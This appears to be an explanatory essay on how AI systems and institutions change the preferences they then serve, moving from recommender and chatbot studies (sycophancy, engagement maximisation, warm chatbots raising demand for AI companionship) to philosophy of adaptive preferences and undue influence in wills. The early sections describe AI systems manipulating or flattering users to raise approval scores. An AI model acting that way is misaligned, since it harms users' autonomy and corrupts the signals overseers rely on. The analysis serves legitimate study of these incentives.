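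The people in these examples needn't have been manipulated at the start. Charlie's therapy chatbot has learned to satisfy the preferences he had when he signed up. If he approved of some unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it. A person's first recorded preferences may be no more their own than their later ones.

Even a system that always serves a person's initial preferences can change what that person wants by doing so. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step, but the assistant should still keep pushing him if it goes by his initial preferences.

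### Recommendations and human approval

Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing training methods resemble these ways of scoring. Many recommender systems learn to maximise total engagement, such as clicks, over a series of recommendations. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so maximising total clicks is close to the first row of Bob's table. A user who becomes more excitable, or more interested in a single subject, may click more.

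Developers usually have people compare a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. People judge an answer after reading it, so the answer can affect their judgement, which makes this training more like the bottom row. By that standard, influencing Bob scores +100 instead of +10, even if the system gets only one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

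The comparisons greatly simplify real training. The examples are also made up, so they show that each way of scoring can go wrong, but not how often it does. They still cast doubt on the idea that a company can make its product harmless just by caring whether users are satisfied. Carroll and colleagues examined several remedies and found that each either left some bad influence in place or was too cautious to be much use.

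### A month with a friendly chatbot

The 2024 paper had no data from real users. In December 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues reported experiments with real users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They were studying emotional attachment to AI, but they also examined whether using a certain kind of AI makes people want more of it.

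Researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions told jokes, simulated emotions and disclosed things about themselves, as if trying to form a relationship. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or politics. In a second experiment, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

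| Warm versions compared with cold ones | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, after a month of use | +5.8 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, a month after one conversation | +1.3 (not statistically significant) |

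People who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold version, although the warm version's advantage in enjoyment had shrunk by about 60%. Their emotional and social health was no better. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised the intention to seek companionship by a further 7.5 points.

A company that surveyed its users after a month would therefore find more demand for companions among the users it had given one. It could report this as evidence that it was building what people want. The result would also depend on the measure, since enjoyment ratings would show the appeal of warmth wearing off, while questions about future use would show demand rising. Developers often use ratings from single conversations, which would measure the warm versions when they are most appealing.

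This is good evidence that the influence is possible, since the researchers assigned the versions at random. It is weaker evidence that demand feeds on itself. Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship later, but they describe this as an association, and they measured intentions rather than behavior. The 5.8-point difference is between warm and cold versions, so some of it could come from the cold ones putting people off. The researchers also set the warmth of each version themselves, and didn't test whether training a model on approval would lead it to create demand through warmth.

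After the month, people who had used a warm version also agreed more that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought they aren't. If a government asked the public whether AI systems should have rights, the companies would already have influenced the answer by deciding how friendly to make their chatbots.

### Changing the population before the count

Someone who expects an aggregator to act on people's values has a reason to change those values first, even if the aggregator influences nobody. Baum applies this to proposals that a future AI system should follow the combined values of society. His argument is conceptual, and in 2024 he noted that such systems were rare and mostly for research. But the more powerful the system is, the more someone can gain by changing the values it will measure.

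Baum argues that the result of any such system depends on whose values it counts, how it measures them, and how it combines them. The designers can bias all three, and outsiders can influence the first two without changing the design. Outsiders can spread propaganda or force a minority to assimilate, but they can also publish good arguments or teach ethics in schools. Baum calls all of these manipulation, a much broader use of the word than usual, because he wants to leave open which of them are bad.

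In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system and, with the best intentions, designs it to follow the values of everyone alive. Another country spends its money on weapons and kills everyone in the first. The system then follows the values of the killers. Baum thinks something similar has already happened, more slowly. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a far larger share of the population of the Americas, so a system that counts only the living gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have.

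Discounting preferences by origin wouldn't help in these cases. The survivors may have formed their values through careful reflection, without being deceived, so their preferences would pass any test of how they were formed. The count is biased because of who is missing from it. The same is true when a government encourages births in one group and sterilises members of another. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could bias the count much faster by copying the ones that agreed with him.

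Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good influences from bad ones, and that they can't get it from society's combined values. If they asked the population whether a campaign to change its values had been acceptable, the campaign would have influenced the answer. He considers relying on existing law, which forbids murder in most places. But in a dictatorship, nobody has voted on the law, and a rule that counts all living adults doesn't rule out killing some of them. The objection to killing them then has to come from an ethical view that doesn't depend on counting what people value.

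Designers could try to avoid this by using the values people held before the campaign began. That would protect them from a propagandist, but also lock in whatever they valued at the time. Baum's example of a good manipulation is the women's suffrage movement, and many of the voters who could have judged it beforehand were men who opposed it.

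## Can an aggregator subtract its own influence?

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings could try to work out how much the chatbot has changed what those users want, and then ignore the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a system whose actions affect preferences. Three of them, which use Bob's preferences at each moment, his first preferences or his last ones, give the bad results already described. The other five are different attempts to stop a system from benefiting from its own influence.

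### Four attempts to remove the reward for influence

One rule scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This avoids locking in the person's initial preferences. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy habits of thought even without his therapy chatbot, the chatbot has to serve the preferences he would have had after questioning them. But the rule can still reward influence. Derek wants to be a poet, but hates the life once his assistant has pushed him into it. Without the assistant, he would never have become a poet and would have kept the ambition. The rule therefore scores each step by that ambition, and the assistant keeps pushing him into a life he hates. The rule also gives a system no credit for helping someone reach better preferences than he would have reached alone.

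A stricter rule lets the system satisfy people only in ways that leave every possible sequence of their preferences exactly as likely as if it had done nothing. This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out most useful activity. For example, an assistant that recommends a good novel may change what its user wants to read next. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can follow the rule only by doing nothing.

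Designers could instead make the system consider only the next step, so that it can't gain from preferences it will produce later. This doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets its clicks immediately. It can also be hard to tell whether a system considers only the next step. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its prediction includes what the user does afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company keeps retraining the predictor on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually choose as if it had planned for the whole period. They add that real recommenders are messier, which may weaken the effect.

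The designers might also pick one set of preferences as authoritative and use it throughout. They could use Harsanyi's true preferences, or follow Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This works if the designers choose well, but they wanted a rule because they didn't know how to choose. They would probably need to side with the original Bob and the later Diana, even though the two cases have the same numbers. Even a defensible choice doesn't rule out influence, since serving Derek's ambition destroys that ambition.

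### Acting only when every possible self agrees

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal doesn't require designers to choose among a person's possible preferences. The system may follow a policy π only if

*EU*(π, θ) ≥ *EU*(π₀, θ) for every θ the person could come to have,

where π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing, and *EU*(π, θ) is the expected total score of π when the preferences θ score every step. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that no alternative is better by some of the person's possible preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

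In Bob's case only inaction passes. Take any policy that lasts *n* steps and shows him conspiracy theories *k* times on average.

1. The original Bob scores each showing at −100 and each step of inaction at +10, so he gives the policy 10(*n* − *k*) − 100*k*, which is 10*n* − 110*k*.
2. He gives constant inaction 10*n*.
3. The policy therefore fails by his preferences whenever *k* is above 0.
4. The altered Bob would welcome any number of showings, since each one gains him 200 points compared with inaction. But the rule requires both Bobs to agree.

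Inaction always passes, because no set of preferences can rate it below itself. The altered Bob scores inaction at −100 per step, but he can't veto it.

The rule does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but Taylor's current preferences, the cook's and the teacher's all rank both careers above staying stuck. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either one. The rule doesn't restrict which career the system promotes or how, so a company that sells cookery courses could have it promote cooking, even by lying.

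The unanimity rule also forbids some influence that adding up a person's scores at each moment would reward. Suppose a woman scores each step of inaction at 5 and each step of influence at 0, and being influenced would raise both scores by 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The rule forbids the influence because she prefers inaction both before and after the change.

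The table shows the action each of the five rules selects in four of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Where a rule allows several actions, the table lists the least desirable one.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Diana, while tired | Reader offered clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the preferences they would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Leave her alone | Clickbait |
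| Allow no change in the course of preferences | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Real news |
| Consider only the next step | Leave him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Push him to write | Leave her alone | Clickbait, until the reader is disillusioned |
| Use one privileged set of preferences | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
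| Require unanimity | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Real news |

The two rules that avoid every clearly bad result do so by never acting, since real news counts as inaction in the reader's case. But inaction can also do harm. Suppose a cult has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will stay one unless somebody intervenes. Under the unanimity rule, a system would need the altered Bob's approval to offer him accurate evidence. He might well prefer not to see it, and the rule would then leave the cult's influence in place.

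### Penalties and budgets

A designer who finds a ban on influence too strict can penalize influence instead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes lowering a system's score when it induces a preference shift, meaning a change in preferences that would not have occurred without the system's action.

Whether a penalty removes the system's incentive to influence Bob depends on its size. Suppose the system loses *p* points for every step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. Compared with doing nothing, constant influence loses 110 points on the first step and gains 90 − *p* on each later step. A penalty of 90 or more therefore removes the incentive however far ahead the system plans. With a penalty of 80, constant influence still has the higher total score from the thirteenth step onwards. A penalty of 90 or more would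 also stop Diana's trainer from nudging her, because her numbers are identical to Bob's.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits instead of a price. They compare the system with a baseline policy, π₀, which need not be inaction. Their measure of divergence at time *t* is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ*ₜ* under π], E[θ*ₜ* under π₀])

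The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*, and Δ(*t*) must never exceed a cap, δ. The budget is meant to limit the total amount of change and the cap to limit its speed.

The formulas don't quite do this. Suppose a resident's support for the incinerator would stay at 50 out of 100 without a chatbot, and the company sets a cap of 5 and a budget of 40. The chatbot shows her accurate emission records, and her support rises to 54 and stays there. The gap is 4 points every month, so the total reaches 44 in the eleventh month and exceeds the budget, although her support hasn't changed since the first. But a push of 5 points in the month of the vote would use only 5 points of the budget. The cap doesn't limit speed either, because it applies to the size of the gap, so it allows a jump of 5 points overnight but forbids a drift of 6 points over ten years. Kanwal and Tran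 could fix this by capping the change in the gap from one step to the next.

Comparing averages can also hide a chatbot's influence. If the chatbot moved half the town from 50 to 80 and the other half from 50 to 20, the average would still be 50, and a designer who compared town averages would find no difference. Measuring the difference for each resident would avoid this, but nobody can observe the same resident both with and without the chatbot.

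All these methods therefore depend on a forecast of how preferences would develop under policies that nobody has tried. Carroll and colleagues think designers could learn to make this forecast from a large and varied group of people, if people in the same state of mind tend to change in the same way. They tested their 2022 method on simulated users. Kanwal and Tran sketch a method without testing it, and leave others to choose the distance measure, budget, cap and baseline. Neither paper shows that its limits would work on real people.

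### Without the system, compared with what?

To say that a system changed what people want, we have to say what they would have wanted without it. Researchers studying social media have compared recommendation systems with posts in date order, random posts, other recommenders and no platform at all. A system's influence might look large compared with one of these and small compared with another. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing real news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by readers' votes might show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

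None of these baselines is free of influence. In the town where one party owns the radio station, a resident without a chatbot still listens to that station. A chatbot that gave her an accurate account of the party's record would move her away from the baseline, so a rule against such changes would preserve the party's influence on her. Kanwal and Tran accept a version of this point. They think a baseline without intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not where people's existing preferences encode harm, as with discrimination or addiction.

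Including other systems in the baseline can also hide influence. Suppose five chatbots all favour the same party, and anyone who gave up one of them would switch to another. Removing any one chatbot would have no effect, even though the five together may have decided an election. Each company could honestly report that it had looked for its own influence and found none. To detect the combined influence, a regulator would have to compare the town with one that had none of the five.

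If everyone uses such systems, there may be no such town. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which every person has an AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her values towards that estimate. If she has moved to 60 on some scale while the estimate is still 50, and the strength of the pull is 0.2, the assistant moves her back by 2 points. Her neighbours' values also pull on hers, so a woman who gave up her assistant would still be influenced by friends who had kept theirs. Data from before the assistants existed would come from people living in different circumstances.

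Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant tied too rigidly to its user's past values can stop her from adapting when circumstances change. They assume that each set of circumstances has a best-fitting set of values, which is convenient for a simulation but controversial as a claim about ethics. Still, a system could plausibly change people's preferences, as in their model, by trying to be faithful to them.

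A neutral baseline has the opposite fault in teaching and therapy, where it treats the intended change as contamination. A pupil who comes to enjoy algebra has moved away from what she would have wanted without her teacher, as has a patient who stops wanting to punish himself without his therapist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the main reason to use such systems. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. That is sensible, but someone has to decide whether the tutor is open-minded or dogmatic, so the divergence measures how far the system's influence departs from one the designers already approve of.

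### What would make influence legitimate?

If some influence is legitimate, an aggregator should subtract only the rest, so it needs a way to tell the two apart. Carroll and colleagues report a proposal from the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. By this standard, the canteen manager could get 70% approval whether she put salad or burgers first. Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge may have produced the favourable judgement. He suggests asking whether people would agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial. In the canteen, the nudge could pass this test only for the 50 diners who initially wanted salad first, so the manager gets no credit for approval that her arrangement of the counter produced.

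The unanimity rule extends Pettigrew's idea from two moments to every set of preferences a person could come to have. A person's agreement both before and after an influence is good evidence that the influence is acceptable, but requiring it is too strict. For example, Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, and Holt didn't want the child who changed Holt's mind about parenting.

Kanwal and Tran combine later endorsement with other conditions, including that the system should not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This distinguishes Bob from Diana, since his conspiracy theories are false and her trainer needn't tell her anything untrue. It also distinguishes the forged emissions report from the engineer's records. But someone has to decide which beliefs are errors, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreement from the condition,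 so Marta's patriotic films could pass it. Requiring later endorsement wouldn't rule them out either, because she would judge the films by the values they gave her.

### Changing who informs and who counts

Some institutional measures reduce the problem without a formula for preferences.

A company could survey people before it launches a chatbot and keep their answers. It couldn't then claim that demand it had created already existed, and if Bob later became a conspiracy theorist, there would be evidence that he once objected. But the survey would delay the launch, and the company would have to hold sensitive records for years. The answers would also go out of date, and people born after the survey would have none. If the company made the chatbot satisfy the old answers, it would lock people into them. It could instead use the answers to notice when people's preferences have changed a lot,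 and ask them about the change.

Regulators could also require companies to keep some people off a system, or to give different groups different versions. The second option has the large advantage of not needing a neutral baseline. For instance, comparing canteens that put salad first with canteens that put burgers first would give the manager the evidence that her own survey couldn't. But under either option, some people would go without a useful service or get a worse version, perhaps for years. Friends in different groups also influence one another, which makes the comparison less reliable, and the results are averages, so they don't show how much the system changed any one person's preferences.

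Such comparisons are possible even for a very popular system. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study, run before the 2018 American elections, in which removing people's access to Facebook reduced their news consumption and political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. But those people had already used Facebook, so the study compares users with former users and can't show what either group would have wanted if Facebook had never existed.

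Separating the body that informs people from the body that counts their preferences addresses a different problem, which is the incentive to influence them. The system had a reason to influence Bob because it also received the score that his changed preferences produced. If one office sends residents information about the incinerator, another runs the vote, and neither gains from the result, neither office has that incentive. Running two offices costs more than running one, and propagandists would have a good reason to try to take control of the one that informs residents.

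Separation is harder with a chatbot, which has to learn what its user wants to be able to help her. Keeping the two functions fully apart would mean giving up much of the personalisation people like. A company could have outside judges, rather than users, rate the answers, but Carroll and colleagues point out that training would then reward influence over the judges.

Asking people again after disclosing the influence avoids the baseline problem, because each person judges the influence for themselves. But people may tire of repeated questions, and disclosure doesn't always undo an influence, as happened with the biased writing assistants. The aggregator would also have a motive to describe its own influence favorably, so a separate body should disclose it.

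An easier measure is to let users correct a system as they go. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who spend longest on tempting content but get more from something else. A user can steer an algorithm that maximises engagement only if she plans far enough ahead, by refusing some content now to get better recommendations later. Otherwise the algorithm steers her. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button to show that she isn't interested, greatly reduces how far ahead she has to plan. But the model assumes that her interests stay fixed during a session. The button would help a user whose preferences the system had inferred wrongly, but the altered Bob would have no reason to press it.

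## Does discounting a manipulated preference wrong the person who holds it?

Even if a company could measure exactly how far its system had changed Bob, it would still have to decide how much his new preferences should count. The usual argument for discounting them has three steps:

1. Manipulation caused the preference.
2. So the preference isn't autonomous.
3. So it should count for less.

Theories of autonomy mostly concern the step from 1 to 2. The step from 2 to 3 needs the further premise that only autonomous preferences deserve full weight, which people often take for granted.

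Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that the state has a prima facie obligation to help citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, because this is part of respecting them as persons. He thinks whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect. He contrasts Mary, who has good reasons for wanting to be a painter, with Jim, whose taste for detective fiction came about in a bad way, and expects us to see a reason to help Mary that doesn't apply to Jim. But this is an obligation to help people, so a state that owes Jim no help in getting detective novels may still owe him an equal vote on whether to close the library.

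In *Respect for what?*, Grill thinks a badly formed preference still has a claim to respect. For Grill, respecting a preference means taking oneself to have some reason to satisfy it, and even fair criticism of how someone formed the preference doesn't remove that reason. Grill does give priority to informed and coherent preferences. If we extend this to manipulation, which isn't Grill's main subject, the preference of the resident who believed the forged emissions report would get less weight. But so would the preference of a resident who had misread an accurate report, so the discount would be for ignorance and not for having been manipulated.

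### The fox and the widows

Philosophers have argued longest about the missing premise in connection with adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, Karavolas (2017) describes Elster's fox, who turns against the grapes because he can't reach them, through a process that happens "behind the back" of the fox. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit the sort of person they want to be. For example, a runner with ruined knees might set out to love swimming and succeed. Unlike the fox, she knows what she is doing and why. But both end up content with what they can get, and a survey of their preferences wouldn't distinguish them.

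The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more interested in what such contentment proves. Sen cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill and none chose "indifferent", although widows were among the worst-off people in the society and lacked basic nutrition. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who accepted lower wages than men for heavier work in a brick kiln, and women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and saw nothing wrong with that.

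Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration. She thinks we need an account of what people have a right to expect in order to distinguish him from Jayamma. She offers a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, and argues that governments should give everyone real access to them, whether or not people ask for it.

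Karavolas objects that the widows were mistaken about their condition and didn't prefer illness to health. That seems right, and it makes the survey a better example of bad evidence than of an adaptive preference. Still, the argument about evidence doesn't depend on calling it one. If people report being well whether or not they are ill, their reports are weak evidence of their health.

Even when deprivation has shaped people's answers, it doesn't follow that an official should give those answers less weight. Suppose a clinic divides its hours according to how much need people report. Widowers report a need of 6 out of 10, and widows report 2, though an examination would put the widows' need at 8. (These figures are invented.) If the clinic halves the weight of the widows' answers, their need counts as 1, and they get even less time when they should get more. Sen's and Nussbaum's argument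 supports examining the widows or giving them a right to see a doctor.

### Sensible choices among bad options

The philosopher Serene Khader argues that observers often mistake reasonable preferences for adaptive ones, and she identifies three ways this happens. As Ann Cudd explains in her review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions that don't support it, and that they might change after scrutiny and experience of better conditions.

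An observer may mistake a choice among bad options for what someone wants all things considered. If the town's residents vote against weekly rubbish collection when the council would close the library to pay for it, their vote doesn't show that they like uncollected rubbish. An observer may also overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she angered her husband. An observer may also mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation.

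In the first two cases, we may not need to discount the preference, because we have misdescribed it. Cudd makes a related criticism of Khader, asking why we should call a preference adaptive if the choice is sensible and only the conditions are bad.

Khader also denies that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy, partly because calling them that would encourage disrespectful policies, such as urging people to abandon their values. Cudd replies that this draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral premises. A policy can be insulting even if the view behind it is correct, so Khader could accept that these preferences are failures of autonomy and keep much of her objection to the policies. If we reject the step from 2 to 3, we can admit that Jayamma's acceptance of low wages isn't autonomous and still deny that officials may ignore what she says.

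Donald Bruckner goes further in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, arguing that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The swimmer would pass easily, and so might someone who never planned to like swimming but is glad she does after thinking about it. If she has good reason to swim now, it would be odd to deny her a say about closing the pool because she once preferred running.

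Reflection can go wrong too. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people make a peculiar error of reasoning by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a woman rejected by an employer might say that she never wanted a "demanding" job, when she used the word to mean "interesting" before the rejection and "exhausting" afterwards. This would be a reason to question her about the job, but much less clearly a reason to give her opinion of it less weight, since most people's political opinions contain worse mistakes.

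### Losing a say twice

Rosa Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, asks whether a state can label people's preferences "adaptive" without disrespecting them. She distinguishes primary recognition respect, which requires letting people live by their own convictions, from secondary recognition respect, which requires treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's list of capabilities provides the first, because nobody has to use the opportunities on it. But Terlazzo thinks that when a state declares what makes a life fully human, it divides citizens into those it trusts to know their own good and those it doesn't.

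Terlazzo accepts that one person may tell another that he is wrong about what matters, but a state has obligations to all its citizens that a neighbour lacks. She suggests that a definition of adaptive preferences in keeping with political liberalism would count someone's failure to want education, for example, as adaptive only if that person had lacked real access to it. This definition places the fault in the person's circumstances and doesn't imply that everyone who rejects education has misunderstood what is good.

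A discount for manipulation does not avoid Terlazzo's objection if officials exclude the deceived resident's vote. They can say that a company forged a report without saying what anyone ought to value, but excluding her vote still puts her in a separate class of citizens. The company has already used her, and now the town takes away her say as well, even though she has done nothing wrong and a neighbour who voted out of spite still has a say.

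The second loss is also likely to fall mainly on people with little power. Suppose 40 of the town's 100 residents live in flats beside the site and get their news only from the company's free newspaper. The campaign deceives 20 of them, but only 6 of the other 60 residents, who have other sources. If the town excludes all 26 votes, the people in the flats cast 20 of the remaining 74, and their share falls from 40% to 27%. Powerful people could also start calling any poor person who disagrees with them "manipulated". Uma Narayan objects to descriptions of veiled women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants to limit state interference by counting any normal adult's uncoerced choice as autonomous. That standard is too generous as an account of manipulation, since it would count the choices of the forger's victims as autonomous,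 but it may be about right as a condition for voting.

A defender of exclusion can reply that the deceived voters lost their say when the company deceived them, and that counting their ballots gives the company 26 extra votes. This is partly right, and exclusion could even protect the people in the flats, who would have to breathe the smoke. But it protects their interests without asking them, and it assumes that their vote reflects only the deception. Some may have wanted the plant for the jobs whatever the report said. Exclusion also denies them the chance to change their minds after hearing about the forgery.

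### What the case for discounting supports

The three main arguments for discounting a manipulated preference are that the manipulator should not profit, that the preference is weak evidence of welfare, and that preferences produced by fraud outvote other people's. Their strength depends on whether the aggregator counts preferences as evidence, as consent or as an equal say.

| Argument | Evidence of welfare | Consent | Equal say |
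|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulator should not profit | Irrelevant to how well off the person is | Strong: the manipulator can't rely on her permission | Supports a penalty for the manipulator, not a smaller vote for her |
| The preference is weak evidence of welfare | Strong, but calls for better evidence | Weak: people may consent to what is bad for them | Weak: a vote needn't serve the voter's welfare |
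| Others are outvoted by a fraud | Irrelevant to how well off the person is | Rarely applies, because the decision is usually hers alone | Strong, but a new vote would answer it |

The argument from weak evidence works well for welfare because someone who answers a survey is a source of information. If an analyst finds a doctor's report more reliable than a widow's answer, he can use the report without overruling her, since she wasn't deciding anything. A voter, however, is helping to make the decision. She may also deliberately vote against her own interests, for instance by supporting a tax that she will pay and others will benefit from. Her vote is then poor evidence of what is good for her, but it would be absurd to discount it for that reason. An official who discounted the deceived resident's vote as weak evidence would need to explain why the same rule didn't apply to the generous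 taxpayer.

The argument about fraud is the best one for interfering with an election. When the deceptive campaign turned a 35 to 65 defeat into a 55 to 45 victory, the 45 honest opponents had a complaint, even if every deceived voter was happy with the plant. But they are entitled to a fair decision, not to one that gives their neighbours half a vote each. The argument fits adaptive preferences badly, because these may not involve fraud. Cudd suggests that adaptive preferences can harm other people by reinforcing oppression. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, for example, might make it harder for other women to ask for more. That may be true, but a woman who accepted low pay after careful and independent thought would have the same effect on other women.

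### Denying the manipulator the benefit

A narrower rule would leave the preference at full weight and stop the party that produced it from benefiting. If the company manipulated a homeowner into allowing a pipe under her garden, it couldn't rely on her permission, but she could still hold it to any promise it made in return. In the incinerator vote, the town could bar the company from running the plant and let another firm bid. The rule also works for the woman whose friend manipulated her into staying away from an abusive partner. Her wish keeps its full weight, and the friend has gained nothing that anyone needs to take from him.

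This can deter manipulation better than correcting the vote does. Suppose the plant is worth £10 million to the company, which has a 45% chance of winning an honest vote. A forged report costs £200,000 and raises the chance to 55%. Let *q* be the probability that the town discovers the forgery in time.

1. Without the forgery, the company can expect 0.45 × £10 million = £4.5 million.
2. If the town responds to a discovered forgery by correcting the vote, the company's chance merely returns to 45%. It can expect £5.5 million − *q* × £1 million − £0.2 million, so forging pays unless *q* is above 80%.
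3. If the town instead bars the company, it can expect (1 − *q*) × £5.5 million − £0.2 million. Forging then stops paying once *q* is above about 15%.

Correction only takes away what the forgery added, while the bar also takes away the company's honest chance of winning.

The rule does not correct the decision. Another firm may still build the plant, and the 45 opponents will have lost because of a lie. The rule also does little against a manipulator who wants the outcome for its own sake, such as a canvasser who sincerely believes the town needs an incinerator. Officials would also need good evidence of who was responsible, because a rival firm might forge a report in the company's favour and let the town discover the forgery.

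Adaptive preferences often leave nobody to penalise, but the rule is still useful. A council that has saved money for decades by refusing weekly rubbish collection shouldn't be able to cite the residents' contentment as a reason to keep refusing. The residents could still cite it if they would rather spend the money on the library.

### Asking people instead of subtracting their votes

Officials could also treat a suspicious origin as a reason to consult people. Khader proposes that institutions start with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out with the people concerned what it means for them and what should change. She thinks people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them in only some areas of life, and may already be resisting in others, so officials can build on what they do want. In the town, officials could ask residents whether they had ever tried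 to get weekly collection, and how they would rank it if it didn't mean losing the library.

This approach treats people as authorities on their own lives, as Terlazzo asks, and it can reveal officials' mistakes. For the same reason, it would be better to consult everyone. If officials called in only the people from the flats, they would be telling those residents that only their opinions needed inspection.

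But consultation may not change anything. Khader admits that people who really don't prefer flourishing are difficult cases for her theory, and deceived residents may also stand by their votes after hearing the truth. Under this rule, their votes then count in full, even if the company's campaign is still the reason for them. Like any plan to ask people again, consultation also takes time and gives whoever chooses the questions some influence over the answers. That influence is a serious problem where the officials and the manipulator are on the same side.

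## How do courts treat wills and elections tainted by undue influence?

Courts already decide what to do with choices that someone else may have produced. English judges have a long-standing rule for wills, and in 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election partly because of how one candidate had reached voters.

### Persuasion and coercion in wills

The jury in *Hall v Hall* (1868) had to decide whether a man had made his will under his wife's undue influence. Nobody doubted that he was sane, according to *Undue Influence*, a newspaper report of the case. The judge, Sir James Wilde, told the jury that persuasion and appeals to affection, gratitude or pity are lawful, but that pressure becomes unlawful when it is enough to "overpower the volition without convincing the judgement". The jury found against the will.

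In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), Sir James Hannen summed up undue influence as "coercion". If a testator (the person making the will) has really come to intend a gift, the will stands, even if he was persuaded by considerations we would condemn. The law firm Wright Hassall gives the example of someone telling a parent that he can't help his own child buy a first home without an inheritance, which is lawful persuasion. This could easily count as manipulation on some of the accounts Noggle describes.

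A court that refuses to enforce a coerced will is rejecting a false record of the testator's preference, not discounting a preference he has. The judges in *Craig v Lamoureux* (1920) described an invalid will as a paper that pretends to express the testator's mind but doesn't. A man coerced by his wife may leave her the house while still wanting his sons to have it, much like the resident who votes for the incinerator because she fears her neighbours. The resident who believed the forged emissions report is more like a testator who has been lied to, which English courts treat separately as fraud.

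### Who has to prove it?

Whoever challenges a will for undue influence must prove that the will resulted from someone using their power to coerce the testator, not just that they had that power. The judges in *Craig v Lamoureux* also required facts inconsistent with any innocent explanation.

*Rea v Rea* is a recent example of how hard it can be to prove undue influence. Anna left her house to her daughter Rita, who lived with her, and told her solicitor that she felt her sons had abandoned her. According to New Square Chambers' *Three Books Conference 2024* (2024), a doctor found that she had the mental capacity to make a will, and neither he nor the solicitor saw any sign of undue influence. The law firm Howes Percival explains that the trial judge nevertheless found that Rita had coerced her, relying on factors such as Anna's vulnerability and Rita's forceful personality. The Court of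 Appeal reversed his decision in 2024. It said that undue influence will commonly be "inherently improbable", since people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection or persuasion than on coercion. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* reports that coercion was no more probable than Anna simply wanting Rita to have more.

Courts treat lifetime gifts differently. The law firm Forsters (2019) explains that a court can presume undue influence if the giver had a relationship of trust and confidence with the recipient and the gift "calls for explanation". For example, if a widow gives most of her savings to the solicitor who manages her affairs, he may have to show that she made the gift freely.

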